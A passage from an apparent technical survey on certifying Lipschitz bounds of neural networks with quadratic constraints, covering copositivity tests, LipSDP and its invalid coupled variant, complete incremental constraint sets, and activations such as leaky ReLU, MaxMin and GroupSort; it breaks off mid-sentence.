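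Another option is to divide the set of vectors z ≥ 0 whose entries add up to 1 into small simplices, the higher-dimensional analogues of triangles. *LP-based Tractable Subcones of the Semidefinite Plus Nonnegative Cone* (2016) restates the known result that if a matrix M is not copositive, zᵀMz is negative at a vertex of any fine enough subdivision. Subdivision can also prove that M is copositive. If the columns of V are the vertices of a piece and VᵀMV has no negative entries, zᵀMz is nonnegative on that piece, so M is copositive if every piece passes this test. *Disjunctive Sum of Squares* (2026) develops this idea for general polynomials. Cutting each edge into four parts gives 4⁹ = 262,144 pieces for a 10 × 10 matrix, so the amount of computation resembles that of branch and bound.

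A vector v ≥ 0 with vᵀMv < 0 proves that M is not copositive. *Integer matrices that are not copositive have certificates* (2013) proves that if such a matrix has integer entries and takes L bits to write down, some violating v takes at most 17L^(3/2) bits. In a search over multipliers, the solver can also use v to exclude the failed candidate by adding the constraint vᵀMv ≥ 0, which is linear in M.

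If the search finds nothing, the next step is the standard relaxation. A decomposition S + N for every sign pattern, or for the single matrix, proves that M is valid. However, solvers return rounded numbers, and even a tiny negative eigenvalue in S would invalidate the proof. Shen and Zhong convert their certificates to exact fractions and check them in integer arithmetic. They shift their matrices slightly into the interior of the copositive set, because rounding can invalidate a certificate on the boundary.

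If the relaxation fails, M may still be valid, and the engineer can try level 1 and then higher levels. Even a rigorous proof that M lies outside some level says nothing about whether the constraint is true. The five-neuron cycle constraint illustrates all three cases:

| t | Search for a violation | Standard relaxation | Level 1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | −0.2 at v = (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) | not needed | not needed | invalid |
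| 2.1 | none exists | fails | succeeds | valid |
| 2.3 | none exists | succeeds | not needed | valid |

Alternating between finer searches and higher levels eventually determines whether M is valid, except possibly when M is valid but its constraint holds with equality at some nonzero input. In that case the procedure may never stop, and the engineer can test M + εI instead, for a small ε > 0. If M is valid, M + εI is strictly valid, so some level accepts it. Any strict property that can be proved with M can also be proved with M + εI if ε is small enough.

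## Bounding the Lipschitz constant with constraints on pairs of inputs

A Lipschitz bound applies to pairs of runs of the same network, so proving it requires constraints on the differences between the two runs. Let dx be the difference between the two network inputs and df the difference between the two outputs. Let dv and dw be the corresponding differences in the neurons' inputs and outputs. The number L is a Lipschitz bound if |df| ≤ L|dx| for every pair of network inputs.

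An incremental quadratic constraint is an inequality

(dv, dw)ᵀ M (dv, dw) ≥ 0

that holds for every pair of inputs to the activation function. Biases disappear from such a proof, because a layer with v = Wx + b has dv = W dx. This simplifies the computation, but it also limits what these constraints can prove.

A tighter Lipschitz bound L certifies a classifier against larger changes to its input. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* shows that if the winning class leads every other class by a score of at least m, no input change shorter than m/(√2 L) can alter the label. Lowering L by a few percent therefore increases this certified radius by about the same percentage.

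### The LipSDP matrix inequality

The slope of ReLU between any two points lies between 0 and 1, so every neuron satisfies dw(dv − dw) ≥ 0. This constraint is an inequality, unlike the complementarity condition it resembles, which is an equality. For example, if a neuron's input rises from −1 to 1, its output rises from 0 to 1, so dv = 2, dw = 1, and the left side is 1. A proof can therefore use this constraint only with a nonnegative weight.

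LipSDP gives neuron i a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 and collects the weights in a diagonal matrix T. For a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W¹Φ(W⁰x + b⁰) + b¹, it looks for the smallest L for which the matrix with block rows

(−L²I, W⁰ᵀT) and (TW⁰, W¹ᵀW¹ − 2T)

is negative semidefinite, meaning that its quadratic form is never positive. At (dx, dw), that form is

|W¹dw|² − L²|dx|² + 2dwᵀT(dv − dw), with dv = W⁰dx.

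The last term is nonnegative for a real network, so the first two sum to at most zero, which is the Lipschitz bound. For a deeper network, dw contains the changes in all layers, and dv depends linearly on dx and dw.

This version, with one weight per neuron, is called LipSDP-Neuron. LipSDP-Layer saves time by using one weight per layer. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP as the least conservative method with polynomial-time guarantees. Vahedi Noori and colleagues found from a three-neuron network that ReLU satisfies more incremental constraints than LipSDP's diagonal multipliers capture, although they had at first suspected that the multipliers might capture them all.

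### The complete incremental set

In Theorem 3, Vahedi Noori and colleagues describe the complete set by treating two runs of n neurons as one run of 2n neurons. The differences dv and dw are linear in the inputs and outputs of the enlarged layer, so an incremental constraint on n neurons is an ordinary constraint on 2n neurons. Theorem 1 then gives one copositivity condition for each pair of sign patterns, for a total of 4ⁿ conditions on 2n × 2n matrices. For three neurons, that is 64 conditions on 6 × 6 matrices.

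We derive a simpler test here. For any two inputs, each neuron has dwᵢ = δᵢdvᵢ for some slope δᵢ between 0 and 1. Conversely, every combination of differences dvᵢ and slopes δᵢ occurs. If dvᵢ is positive, we can raise the input of neuron i from −(1 − δᵢ)dvᵢ to δᵢdvᵢ, which raises its output from 0 to δᵢdvᵢ. If dvᵢ is negative, we use |dvᵢ| in place of dvᵢ and swap the starting and ending values. We can do this for each neuron independently.

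So the pairs (dv, dw) are exactly those with dw = Δdv, where Δ is a diagonal matrix with entries in [0, 1]. If M has blocks A, B and C, as before, M is valid if and only if

A + BΔ + ΔBᵀ + ΔCΔ is positive semidefinite for every such Δ.

Copositivity has disappeared because dv, unlike a vector of absolute values, can have entries of any sign.

There are still infinitely many matrices Δ, but it is often enough to check the 2ⁿ corners, where every slope is 0 or 1. With dv and the other slopes fixed, the constraint is a quadratic function of δᵢ, and the coefficient of δᵢ² is Cᵢᵢdvᵢ². If Cᵢᵢ ≤ 0, the function is concave, so it is smallest at δᵢ = 0 or δᵢ = 1. Moving the slopes one at a time to a minimizing end therefore reaches a corner without increasing the value. For three neurons, this gives eight conditions on 3 × 3 matrices instead of the 64 conditions of Theorem 3, and a semidefinite program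 can impose these eight without relaxation.

This shortcut requires the condition on C. The candidate 0.9dv² − 4dv·dw + 4dw² ≥ 0 holds at slopes 0 and 1, where the left side equals 0.9dv², but it fails when the input rises from −1 to 1. In that case dv = 2 and dw = 1, so the left side is 3.6 − 8 + 4 = −0.4.

For a network with one hidden layer, requiring Cᵢᵢ ≤ 0 excludes no multiplier M that proves a bound. For any such M, setting dx = 0 and changing only the output of neuron i shows that Cᵢᵢ is at most minus the squared length of column i of W¹, so it can't be positive. In deeper networks this argument covers only the last hidden layer, and requiring Cᵢᵢ ≤ 0 in every hidden layer may exclude useful multipliers.

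Theorem 3 also includes the corner conditions. When both runs have the same sign pattern, the difference between their vectors of absolute values can be any vector, so copositivity becomes positive semidefiniteness. The remaining conditions of Theorem 3 cover neurons that switch on or off between the runs, which produces the intermediate slopes.

The slope test is the same condition that defines full-block multipliers, which Carsten Scherer developed in the late 1990s for systems with uncertain parameters. In that setting, Δ stands for the unknown parameters. "Full-block" means that M may relate different parameters to one another, as it relates different neurons here. For a general polytope of matrices Δ, engineers commonly require the whole block C to be negative semidefinite so that checking the corners is enough. In a ReLU layer, only the diagonal entries of C need to be nonpositive,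 because the slopes vary independently.

Incremental constraints, unlike constraints on a single input, therefore can't use the special shape of ReLU. Every function with slopes in [0, 1] satisfies dw = δdv for some δ in that interval, so a multiplier that is valid for differences of ReLU is valid for the whole class, even if each neuron has a different function. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) uses the diagonal multipliers for such mixed layers.

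### Why LipSDP's coupled constraints failed

The original LipSDP had a third version, LipSDP-Network, which contained the false constraint described earlier,

(dw₁ − dw₂) · [(dv₁ − dv₂) − (dw₁ − dw₂)] ≥ 0

for every pair of neurons. The slope test refutes it at once. With slopes 1 and 0, dv = (1, 1) gives dw = (1, 0), and the left side is 1 · (0 − 1) = −1. This happens when the neuron inputs change from (0, −1) to (1, 0).

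Even a small amount of coupling between neurons makes a constraint of the form dwᵀQ(dv − dw) ≥ 0 invalid, and large weights on the individual neurons cannot compensate. If neuron i has slope 1, neuron j has slope 0, and all other differences are zero, the left side reduces to Qᵢⱼdvᵢdvⱼ. It contains no squares of dvᵢ or dvⱼ because dwᵢ(dvᵢ − dwᵢ) is zero at both slopes. The product takes both signs unless Qᵢⱼ = 0. The only valid multipliers in this form are therefore diagonal with nonnegative weights, so any useful constraint between two neurons must have another form.

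The mistake came from misapplying a lemma by Fazlyab and colleagues. The lemma gives the slope condition between neurons at a single input, but the LipSDP proof applies it to differences between two inputs. The proof fixes one input z and uses the shifted function φ(z + d) − φ(z). Each shifted function passes through the origin and has slopes in [0, 1], but neurons with different inputs z have different shifted functions. In the counterexample, the shifted functions are max(0, d) for the first neuron and max(0, d − 1) for the second. At d = 1 they return 1 and 0, so the lemma doesn't apply, because it requires the same function for both neurons.

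The 2019 paper also reported that the fully coupled version gave bounds very close to a simple lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. This closeness is not evidence that the bounds were tight, because an invalid constraint can lower a computed bound toward or below the true constant.

The correction by Pauli and colleagues took time to spread. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, split LipSDP's large matrix condition into smaller ones, with a parameter τ that controls how many neighboring neurons to couple. In a footnote added after publication, they acknowledge the counterexample and state that, in general, only τ = 0 gives a proven bound on the Lipschitz constant. The decomposition remains correct, but the tighter values for larger τ are not proven bounds.

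Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, credit Pauli and colleagues with the refutation and use only LipSDP-Neuron. In their survey, Luo and colleagues give the diagonal set but attribute it to the 2019 lemma, which originally included the coupling. A reader who looks up that lemma may therefore find the invalid version.

### A valid constraint between two neurons

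While studying the complete set, Vahedi Noori and colleagues found a constraint that does relate the differences at two neurons:

(dv₁ − dv₂)² + 2dw₁dw₂ ≥ 0.

Their Theorem 4 combines such inequalities over all pairs of neurons, with any nonnegative weights. Their proof considers two cases. If dv₁ and dv₂ have the same sign, so do dw₁ and dw₂, and both terms are nonnegative. If the signs differ, dw₁dw₂ is at least dv₁dv₂, and the sum is at least dv₁² + dv₂².

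The second case leaves room to spare, and the slope test shows how much. Replace the 2 by a number k and write dwᵢ = δᵢdvᵢ. The resulting matrix has 1 on the diagonal and −1 + kδ₁δ₂/2 off it. It is positive semidefinite when the off-diagonal entry lies between −1 and 1, so the constraint is valid for all slopes exactly when 0 ≤ k ≤ 4. At k = 4, with both slopes equal to 1, the left side is (dv₁ + dv₂)². The stronger constraint

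(dv₁ − dv₂)² + 4dw₁dw₂ ≥ 0

implies the published one, which is the average of this inequality and (dv₁ − dv₂)² ≥ 0.

A network with two neurons shows that the factor matters. Let

f(x) = Φ(x₁) − Φ(½x₁ + (√3/2)x₂).

The gradient is (½, −√3/2) where both neurons are on, and (1, 0) or −(½, √3/2) where only one is on. All three have length 1, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. In terms of the changes dv₁ and dv₂ in the neuron inputs, |dx|² = (4/3)(dv₁² − dv₁dv₂ + dv₂²).

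LipSDP can't prove a bound below √(9/8) ≈ 1.0607 for this network. To see why, consider two imaginary sets of differences:

| | First set | Second set | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| dv | (1, 1) | (1/√3, −1/√3) | |
| dw | (½, ½) | (√3/2, −√3/2) | |
| \|dx\|² | 4/3 | 4/3 | 8/3 |
| \|df\|² | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| dwᵢ(dvᵢ − dwᵢ), for each neuron | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| (dv₁ − dv₂)² + 2dw₁dw₂ | ½ | −1/6 | 1/3 |
| (dv₁ − dv₂)² + 4dw₁dw₂ | 1 | −5/3 | −2/3 |

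The second set is impossible for ReLU because its slopes are 1.5. But a certificate is an algebraic identity that writes L²|dx|² − |df|² as a sum of squares plus weighted constraints, and it must hold for any numbers dv and dw. Summing the identity over the two sets gives (8/3)L² − 3 on the left. On the right, the diagonal constraints cancel and the squares are nonnegative, so L² ≥ 9/8. Weights of 3 for each constraint dwᵢ(dvᵢ − dwᵢ) reach this value, so 9/8 is LipSDP's best bound on L².

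The published constraint between the neurons doesn't change the result, because its sum over the two sets is positive. The stronger constraint rules out this combination because its sum is negative. Minimizing L with the stronger constraint gives about 1.043, which is closer to the true value but still above it.

The complete set proves the exact value 1. Here the Lipschitz claim is itself an incremental constraint on the two neurons:

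(4/3)(dv₁² − dv₁dv₂ + dv₂²) − (dw₁ − dw₂)² ≥ 0.

The coefficients of dw₁² and dw₂² are negative, so we only need to check the four corners, where each slope is 0 or 1. The left side is |dx|² when both slopes are 0, ⅓(dv₁ − 2dv₂)² when they are 1 and 0, ⅓(2dv₁ − dv₂)² when they are 0 and 1, and ⅓(dv₁ + dv₂)² when both are 1. None of these can be negative.

### What the complete incremental set computes

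For a feedforward network, the best bound from the complete incremental set has a simple description. Take a network with two hidden layers, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the diagonal matrices of slopes in those layers. Then

df = W²Δ₂W¹Δ₁W⁰dx.

The norm of this matrix product is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. The complete set's bound is the largest norm over all patterns in which each slope is either 0 or 1. The argument is the same for any number of layers.

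No valid multiplier can certify a smaller bound, because any choice of slopes gives differences dv and dw that satisfy every valid incremental constraint. A certified L must therefore also hold for the corresponding df.

For every L above the largest norm over slopes in [0, 1], the complete incremental set contains a multiplier that certifies the bound L. The proof of the no-loss theorem still works when the pairs (dv, Δdv) replace ReLU's input-output pairs, because these pairs form a closed set that contains every multiple of its members.

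The last step is to replace each intermediate slope with 0 or 1. If we vary one slope and hold the others fixed, every entry of the matrix product changes at a constant rate. The norm is then a convex function of that slope, so it reaches its maximum at 0 or 1.

Wang and colleagues call this largest norm the formal global Lipschitz constant, because it treats every pattern of active neurons as possible. They show that for a single hidden layer and one output, LipSDP is the dual of a standard semidefinite relaxation for computing this constant, and overestimates it by a factor of at most √(π/2), or about 25%. They also cite a 2017 result by Briët and colleagues that approximating a closely related matrix norm within any smaller factor is NP-hard. The complete set removes the remaining error, but requires an exponential amount of computation.

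One can therefore also compute the complete set's bound without a semidefinite program, by listing the 2ⁿ patterns and taking the largest norm. Listing them is faster for a small network. The multipliers are still useful for producing a single algebraic certificate, or for finding a few constraints that give most of the improvement.

### The three-neuron network

Vahedi Noori and colleagues tested their incremental set on a network with three inputs, two neurons in the first hidden layer, one in the second, and two outputs. The first-layer neurons have weights (−0.575, 0.420, 0.050) and (−0.730, 0.200, −1.020). The second-layer neuron combines their outputs with weights 1.120 and −0.630, and its output feeds the two network outputs with weights −0.700 and −1.300.

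There are eight patterns. The product is zero if the third neuron is off or if both of the first two are off, which leaves three patterns to compute. The middle column below gives the length of W¹Δ₁W⁰, the gradient of the third neuron's input. The last column gives that length times √(0.7² + 1.3²) ≈ 1.4765, the length of W².

| First-layer neurons that are on | Length of W¹Δ₁W⁰ | Norm of the full product |
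|---|---|---|
| first only | 0.7995 | 1.1804 |
| second only | 0.8002 | 1.1815 |
| both | 0.8003 | 1.1817 |

The largest value agrees with the bound of 1.1817 that Vahedi Noori and colleagues obtained from the complete set. They used the standard relaxation of copositivity, which evidently did not loosen the bound noticeably. The diagonal multipliers gave 1.2528, and adding the constraints of Theorem 4 did not change it. The computation took 3.6 seconds with the complete set and 0.3 seconds with either of the smaller sets.

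The gap arises because the three lengths are nearly equal. After rescaling, the first layer is almost the same as in the two-neuron network above, where all three gradients have length 1 and LipSDP overestimates the constant by a factor of √(9/8). Multiplying 1.1817 by that factor gives 1.2534, close to the reported 1.2528. The example shows a real weakness of diagonal multipliers, but its weights expose that weakness unusually well, so the 6% gap doesn't predict the gap for a trained network.

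The paper doesn't specify the biases because they don't enter the calculation. They also don't affect this network's true Lipschitz constant. The weight vectors of the first two neurons point in different directions, so some inputs make both neuron inputs positive and the first much larger than the second. The third neuron is then on too, whatever the biases. All three neurons are therefore on throughout some region of inputs, so that constant is 1.1817 to four decimals, which matches the value found by sampling.

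### What differences forget

In other networks, the best pattern may be one that no input produces. Consider

f(x) = Φ(x − 1) − Φ(−x − 1).

This function is x − 1 for x > 1, zero for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and x + 1 for x < −1. Its Lipschitz constant is 1. The first neuron is on only when x > 1 and the second only when x < −1, so they are never both on.

Incremental constraints can't express this. The neuron differences are dv = (dx, −dx), and slopes of 1 at both neurons give df = 2dx. Every valid incremental constraint must allow those slopes, because a ReLU layer produces them for other inputs. For example, when the layer's input changes from (0, 1) to (1, 0), dv = dw = (1, −1). So no set of valid incremental constraints, including the complete one, can prove a bound below 2.

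The bound of 2 is tight for a network with the same weights but different biases. The function Φ(x) − Φ(1 − x) rises from −1 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 2. In general, we can choose biases that put every neuron in any desired state near x = 0. The bound from the complete incremental set is therefore the largest Lipschitz constant that any choice of biases can give. Wang and colleagues also point out that finding the true constant requires information about the biases.

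The bound can take the biases into account if the inputs are restricted to a chosen set. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab, 2020) first computes an interval that contains each neuron's input over that set. A neuron has slope 1 if it is on throughout its interval and slope 0 if it is off throughout. If it could be either, it keeps the full slope range [0, 1]. Fixing a neuron's slope turns its constraint into an equation, so the weight on that constraint may be positive or negative.

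For f on the set −1 ≤ x ≤ 3, the second neuron's input never exceeds zero, so its slope is 0 and the bound drops to 1. On −3 ≤ x ≤ 3, each neuron is on for some inputs and off for others, and the bound returns to 2. Splitting this set at x = 0 lowers the bound to 1 on each half, because at least one neuron is off throughout each half. A change in x that crosses zero is the sum of one change in each half, so 1 is also a valid bound on the whole set.

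### Constraints on both copies

Taking differences can lose information even when a network has no biases. The earlier network f(x) = Φ(x) − Φ(−x) returns its input, but the complete incremental set again gives a bound of 2, because the weights are the same as in the previous example. The two neurons can't both be on, but this fact depends on the inputs themselves, so we lose it when we subtract one run from the other.

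To fix this, the proof keeps the variables from both runs. Let x̄ and x̂ be the two inputs, and treat the neurons of both copies of the network as one layer of 2n neurons. The Lipschitz claim is a quadratic inequality in these variables, and the proof can use every ordinary ReLU constraint on the 2n neurons. Incremental constraints are the special case in which the variables appear only as differences between the two runs.

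For the network that returns its own input, constraints within each copy are enough. Let r = f(x) − x be the error, which a proof must show to be zero. With q₁ = w₁ − x and q₂ = w₂ + x,

−r² = w₁w₂ + q₁q₂ − w₁q₁ − w₂q₂.

The first two terms on the right are nonnegative for ReLU and the last two are zero, so −r² ≥ 0 is a valid constraint. Let r̄ and r̂ be the errors in the two copies, so that df = dx + r̄ − r̂. For any L > 1, set a = √(L² − 1) and N = 2 + 2/a². Then

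L²dx² − df² = (a dx − (r̄ − r̂)/a)² + (N/2)(r̄ + r̂)² + N(−r̄²) + N(−r̂²).

Every term on the right is a square or a valid constraint with a positive weight. This proves every bound above 1, although the weight N grows without limit as L approaches 1.

The same approach recovers the exact constant of any feedforward ReLU network without biases, but the general argument needs one more step. The no-loss theorem requires a strict inequality, and |df|² − L²|dx|² is zero whenever the two inputs are equal. We can make the claim strict by allowing a small error:

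|df|² < L²|dx|² + ε(|x̄|² + |x̂|²), for inputs that are not both zero.

If L is the true Lipschitz constant, this holds for every ε > 0, and the theorem provides a certificate for each ε from the complete set for 2n neurons. Letting ε approach zero proves |df| ≤ L|dx| for every pair of inputs.

A single certificate with a fixed ε gives only a weak bound for inputs that are very close together. For example, if both inputs have length at most 1 and ε is 0.00001, the extra term adds at most 0.002 to L² when the inputs are at least 0.1 apart, but it can add 20 when they are only 0.001 apart. The computation is also harder than the incremental one, because the single-matrix form requires a copositive matrix with 4n rows and the corner test no longer applies.

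## Complete sets for leaky ReLU, MaxMin, Householder and sorting activations

Theorem 1 works because ReLU becomes linear once we fix the sign pattern. Many other activation functions are also linear on each of a few regions, so the same argument gives their complete sets. Some only reorder or reflect their inputs, so they preserve the length of the input vector. Luo and colleagues note that ReLU preserves size only for positive inputs. Engineers use the length-preserving functions to build networks with small Lipschitz constants. *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks* (2026) studies one such design.

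### The recipe, cone by cone

A cone is a set that contains every nonnegative multiple of each of its members. Suppose that finitely many convex cones K₁, K₂, … with flat sides cover the input space, and that F(v) = Aₖv for every v in Kₖ. Let [I; Aₖ] be the identity matrix stacked on top of Aₖ. On Kₖ, the pair (v, w) equals [I; Aₖ]v, so the quadratic form of a multiplier M becomes vᵀNₖv with

Nₖ = [I; Aₖ]ᵀ M [I; Aₖ].

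M is valid if and only if vᵀNₖv ≥ 0 for every v in Kₖ and every k. The proof is the same as for Theorem 1, with cones in place of sign patterns.

To turn this into ordinary copositivity, we describe each cone by its generating rays, vectors whose nonnegative combinations fill the cone. If the rays are the columns of Rₖ, then every v in the cone equals Rₖz for some z ≥ 0, so the condition is that RₖᵀNₖRₖ is copositive. *Cone-Copositive Piecewise Quadratic Lyapunov Functions for Conewise Linear Systems* (Iervolino, Vasca and Iannelli, 2015) uses this step for cones with linearly independent rays and splits other cones into such pieces. For ReLU, the rays are the columns of D, and the recipe gives the matrices M_D of Theorem 1.

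Some of the cones below contain whole lines, which makes the test easier. Suppose Kₖ consists of all v with Cv ≥ 0, where the rows of C are linearly independent. *Overapproximating the Reachable Values Set of Piecewise Affine Systems* (2015) restates a theorem of Martin and Jacobson that the form is nonnegative on Kₖ exactly when Nₖ = CᵀQC + S for some copositive Q and positive semidefinite S. Q has only one row per inequality, however many inputs there are.

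The recipe requires every piece to be linear with no offset. Saturation has pieces with offsets, so it needs the same extra constant coordinate as biases. Curved functions have no finite list of linear pieces. For general static relations, *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* generates candidate inequalities from samples and uses sums of squares to verify each one over a bounded domain.

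### Leaky ReLU and the absolute value

Leaky ReLU returns v for v ≥ 0 and αv for v < 0, where α is usually a small positive number. Setting α = −1 gives the absolute value. For every α,

w = αv + (1 − α)Φ(v),

so if α ≠ 1, we can compute (v, Φ(v)) from (v, w) and vice versa. Vahedi Noori and colleagues use this invertible change of variables to obtain the complete set from Theorem 1 (Corollary 2). It matches each valid multiplier for leaky ReLU with exactly one for ReLU.

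For one neuron and the form av² + 2bvw + cw², the conditions are as follows.

| Activation | α | Positive inputs | Negative inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | a + 2b + c ≥ 0 | a ≥ 0 |
| Leaky ReLU | 0.1 | a + 2b + c ≥ 0 | a + 0.2b + 0.01c ≥ 0 |
| Absolute value | −1 | a + 2b + c ≥ 0 | a − 2b + c ≥ 0 |

The constraint w(v − w) ≥ 0 has a = 0, b = ½ and c = −1. The condition for positive inputs gives 0 in every row. The condition for negative inputs gives 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09 for leaky ReLU, so the constraint is valid for that activation. For the absolute value it gives −2, and the constraint fails at v = −1, where w = 1.

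For α < 1, the positive and negative parts of the inputs are

pᵢ = (wᵢ − αvᵢ)/(1 − α) and qᵢ = (wᵢ − vᵢ)/(1 − α).

The single-matrix description therefore also applies here. Every valid multiplier is a copositive form in these 2n numbers plus multiples of the products pᵢqᵢ. For the absolute value, the equation pᵢqᵢ = 0 becomes wᵢ² = vᵢ².

The no-loss theorem also holds for every activation in this section, because each activation's input-output pairs again form a closed set containing every nonnegative multiple of its members.

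### Householder and MaxMin

The Householder activation depends on a unit vector h, which can be learned. It leaves the input v unchanged if hᵀv > 0 and otherwise returns its reflection Hv, where H = I − 2hhᵀ. The activation therefore replaces the component of v along h with its absolute value and leaves the perpendicular component unchanged.

MaxMin is the special case with two inputs and h = (1, −1)/√2, for which H swaps the two entries. It returns the larger input first, so the sum of the entries doesn't change and their difference becomes its absolute value. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018), by Anil, Lucas and Grosse, shows that networks built from MaxMin have the same expressive power as networks built from the absolute value.

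Each of the two pieces covers a half-space, and for every v, a closed half-space bounded by a plane through the origin contains v or −v. A quadratic form has the same value at both, so if it is nonnegative on the half-space, it is nonnegative everywhere. M is therefore valid exactly when

[I; I]ᵀ M [I; I] and [I; H]ᵀ M [I; H]

are both positive semidefinite. This is Theorem 5 of Vahedi Noori and colleagues. A semidefinite program can impose the two conditions directly, without any relaxation.

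For example, consider the candidate constraint w₁² − v₁² ≥ 0 for MaxMin. Its left side is 0 on the first piece and v₂² − v₁² on the second, and the second expression is not positive semidefinite. The constraint fails at v = (−2, 1), where w₁ = 1 and the left side is −3. Although w₁ ≥ v₁ always holds, squaring both sides may not preserve the inequality when v₁ is negative.

Both conditions in Theorem 5 hold for all v, so the identity function and the function that always swaps its inputs satisfy every valid constraint for MaxMin. At each input v, the complete set permits exactly two outputs, v and Hv. These are equal when hᵀv = 0, so a continuous function can switch from one to the other there. The constraints for a single ReLU neuron leave the same ambiguity.

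### Layers with several groups

In practice, a layer applies MaxMin to many separate pairs of neurons. Vahedi Noori and colleagues left the grouped versions as a conjecture, and no later paper appears to have settled it. Here we use the cone-by-cone recipe to derive an exact description.

N groups have 2ᴺ pieces, and each piece is the set where N given expressions ±hᵢᵀvᵢ are nonnegative. Here vᵢ is the input to group i. With two or more groups, a piece and its mirror image no longer cover the whole space, so positive semidefiniteness is too strict. For example, if the groups are (v₁, v₂) and (v₃, v₄), then

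(w₁ − w₂)(w₃ − w₄) ≥ 0

is valid because both gaps are nonnegative, but the form on each piece is plus or minus a product of two independent variables. The theorem of Martin and Jacobson gives the right condition, with an N × N copositive matrix for each piece. For up to four groups, the standard relaxation of copositivity is exact.

A single-matrix description exists too. For MaxMin, let pᵢ and qᵢ be the positive and negative parts of the difference between the two inputs of group i. The output gap is then pᵢ + qᵢ. Every valid multiplier is the sum of

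- squares,
- a copositive form in the 2N numbers pᵢ and qᵢ,
- multiples of the products pᵢqᵢ, and
- terms that contain the output sum minus the input sum of some group as a factor.

To prove this, we set each output sum equal to its input sum, which removes only terms of the last kind. The group sums can take any values, so we can complete the squares in them. This leaves a quadratic form in p and q that is nonnegative whenever every pᵢqᵢ is zero. By the earlier result for ReLU, such a form is copositive up to multiples of the pᵢqᵢ. A MaxMin layer with 60 neurons therefore needs a 60 × 60 copositive matrix, half the size of the one for 60 ReLUs.

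### Sorting three numbers

GroupSort, introduced by Anil, Lucas and Grosse, generalizes MaxMin by sorting the entries of each group. A group of three has six orderings, and each gives a cone on which the function is a fixed permutation. *ExLipBaB* (2026) divides GroupSort into these pieces to compute exact Lipschitz constants. Theorem 5 doesn't cover groups of three, because some orderings require a cyclic shift, which is not a reflection. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) points out that the permutation matrices need not be symmetric and builds the sort from several steps.

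If the outputs are in descending order, we can write them as

w = s(1, 1, 1) + a(1, 0, 0) + b(1, 1, 0),

where s is the smallest entry, b is the gap between the lower two and a is the gap between the upper two. The number s can have either sign, while a and b are nonnegative. For each ordering, v is a permutation of w, so the constraint becomes a quadratic form in (s, a, b).

The copositive matrix Q in Martin and Jacobson's theorem now has size 2, for which the standard relaxation is exact. M is therefore valid if and only if, for each of the six orderings, subtracting c·ab for some c ≥ 0 leaves a positive semidefinite form. These six small conditions, each with its own unknown c, describe the complete set.

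One example is the claim that the spread of the outputs is at least the difference between the first two inputs, that is, (w₁ − w₃)² − (v₁ − v₂)² ≥ 0.

| Position of v₁ and v₂ | (v₁ − v₂)² | Left side | Choice of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| upper two | a² | b² + 2ab | 2 |
| lower two | b² | a² + 2ab | 2 |
| largest and smallest | (a + b)² | 0 | 0 |

Each row covers two orderings. The claim passes, although only the last row would pass without the term c·ab.

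A group of g entries has g − 1 gaps and g! orderings, each of which needs one condition. The relaxation remains exact with up to four gaps, which allows a single group of up to five entries. A group of five needs 120 conditions. With several groups, the numbers of orderings multiply and the numbers of gaps add. Two groups of three need 36 conditions, and the relaxation is still exact because they have four gaps in total.

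### Why rewriting MaxMin with ReLUs loses information

One can also build MaxMin from two ReLUs:

w₁ = v₂ + Φ(v₁ − v₂), w₂ = v₂ − Φ(v₂ − v₁).

The complete set for ReLU provides the one for leaky ReLU but not the one for MaxMin, because the matrix that turns v into the ReLU inputs is singular for MaxMin. It maps v and v + (1, 1) to the same inputs, which always have the form (d, −d). Since d and −d can't both be positive, the two ReLU outputs r₁ and r₂ always satisfy −r₁r₂ ≥ 0 in MaxMin. This inequality is false for a general ReLU layer, for example at the inputs (1, 1), so its multiplier is valid for MaxMin but not for ReLU.

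If the solver has the complete ReLU set, the rewriting still loses no precision for claims about a single input. The no-loss theorem holds for any weights, including singular ones. Precision is lost when the solver uses constraints on differences. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, by Pauli, Havens and colleagues, applies LipSDP to the rewritten MaxMin and obtains a best Lipschitz bound of √2, although the true constant is 1.

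This number arises because incremental ReLU constraints let the slopes of the two ReLUs take any values in [0, 1] independently. In the actual function, Φ(d) − Φ(−d) = d, so the slopes always add up to 1. If both slopes are 1, as the constraints allow, the input change dv = (1, 0) gives dw = (1, 1), which is longer by a factor of √2. The complete incremental set for ReLU also allows those slopes, so it can't improve the bound.

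### What sum preservation adds

In the false example, the sum of the entries changes by 1 at the input and by 2 at the output. Sorting never changes the sum of a group, and Pauli, Havens and colleagues turn this fact into quadratic constraints. For one group, let σ and ω be the changes in the input sum and the output sum. Their constraint combines

|dv|² − |dw|² ≥ 0

with any multiples, positive or negative, of the expressions σ² − ω², σω − ω² and σω − σ². The inequality holds because sorting is 1-Lipschitz, and the three expressions are zero because σ = ω. For Householder activations, the component perpendicular to h plays the role of the sum.

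Pauli, Havens and colleagues do not claim that these constraints are complete. Our analysis here shows that completeness depends on the size and number of groups.

For a single MaxMin group, nothing is missing in the sense that matters for proofs. The change in the output gap can be any number no larger in size than the change dg in the input difference v₁ − v₂. By the S-lemma, every valid incremental constraint is a nonnegative multiple of the Lipschitz inequality, plus squares, plus terms with the factor e = ω − σ. The published set lacks some of these terms, such as e·dg, but it contains −ke² for every k. Since

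e·dg + ε dg² = (√ε dg + e/(2√ε))² − e²/(4ε),

it reaches the missing terms in the limit as ε approaches zero. The same argument works for a single Householder group of any size.

For a group of three, the published set is incomplete. It permits dv = (2, −1, −1) with dw = (−2, 1, 1), since these have equal sums and lengths. But the change in the largest entry must lie between the smallest and largest changes in the inputs, and −2 does not. A quadratic constraint that excludes this pair is

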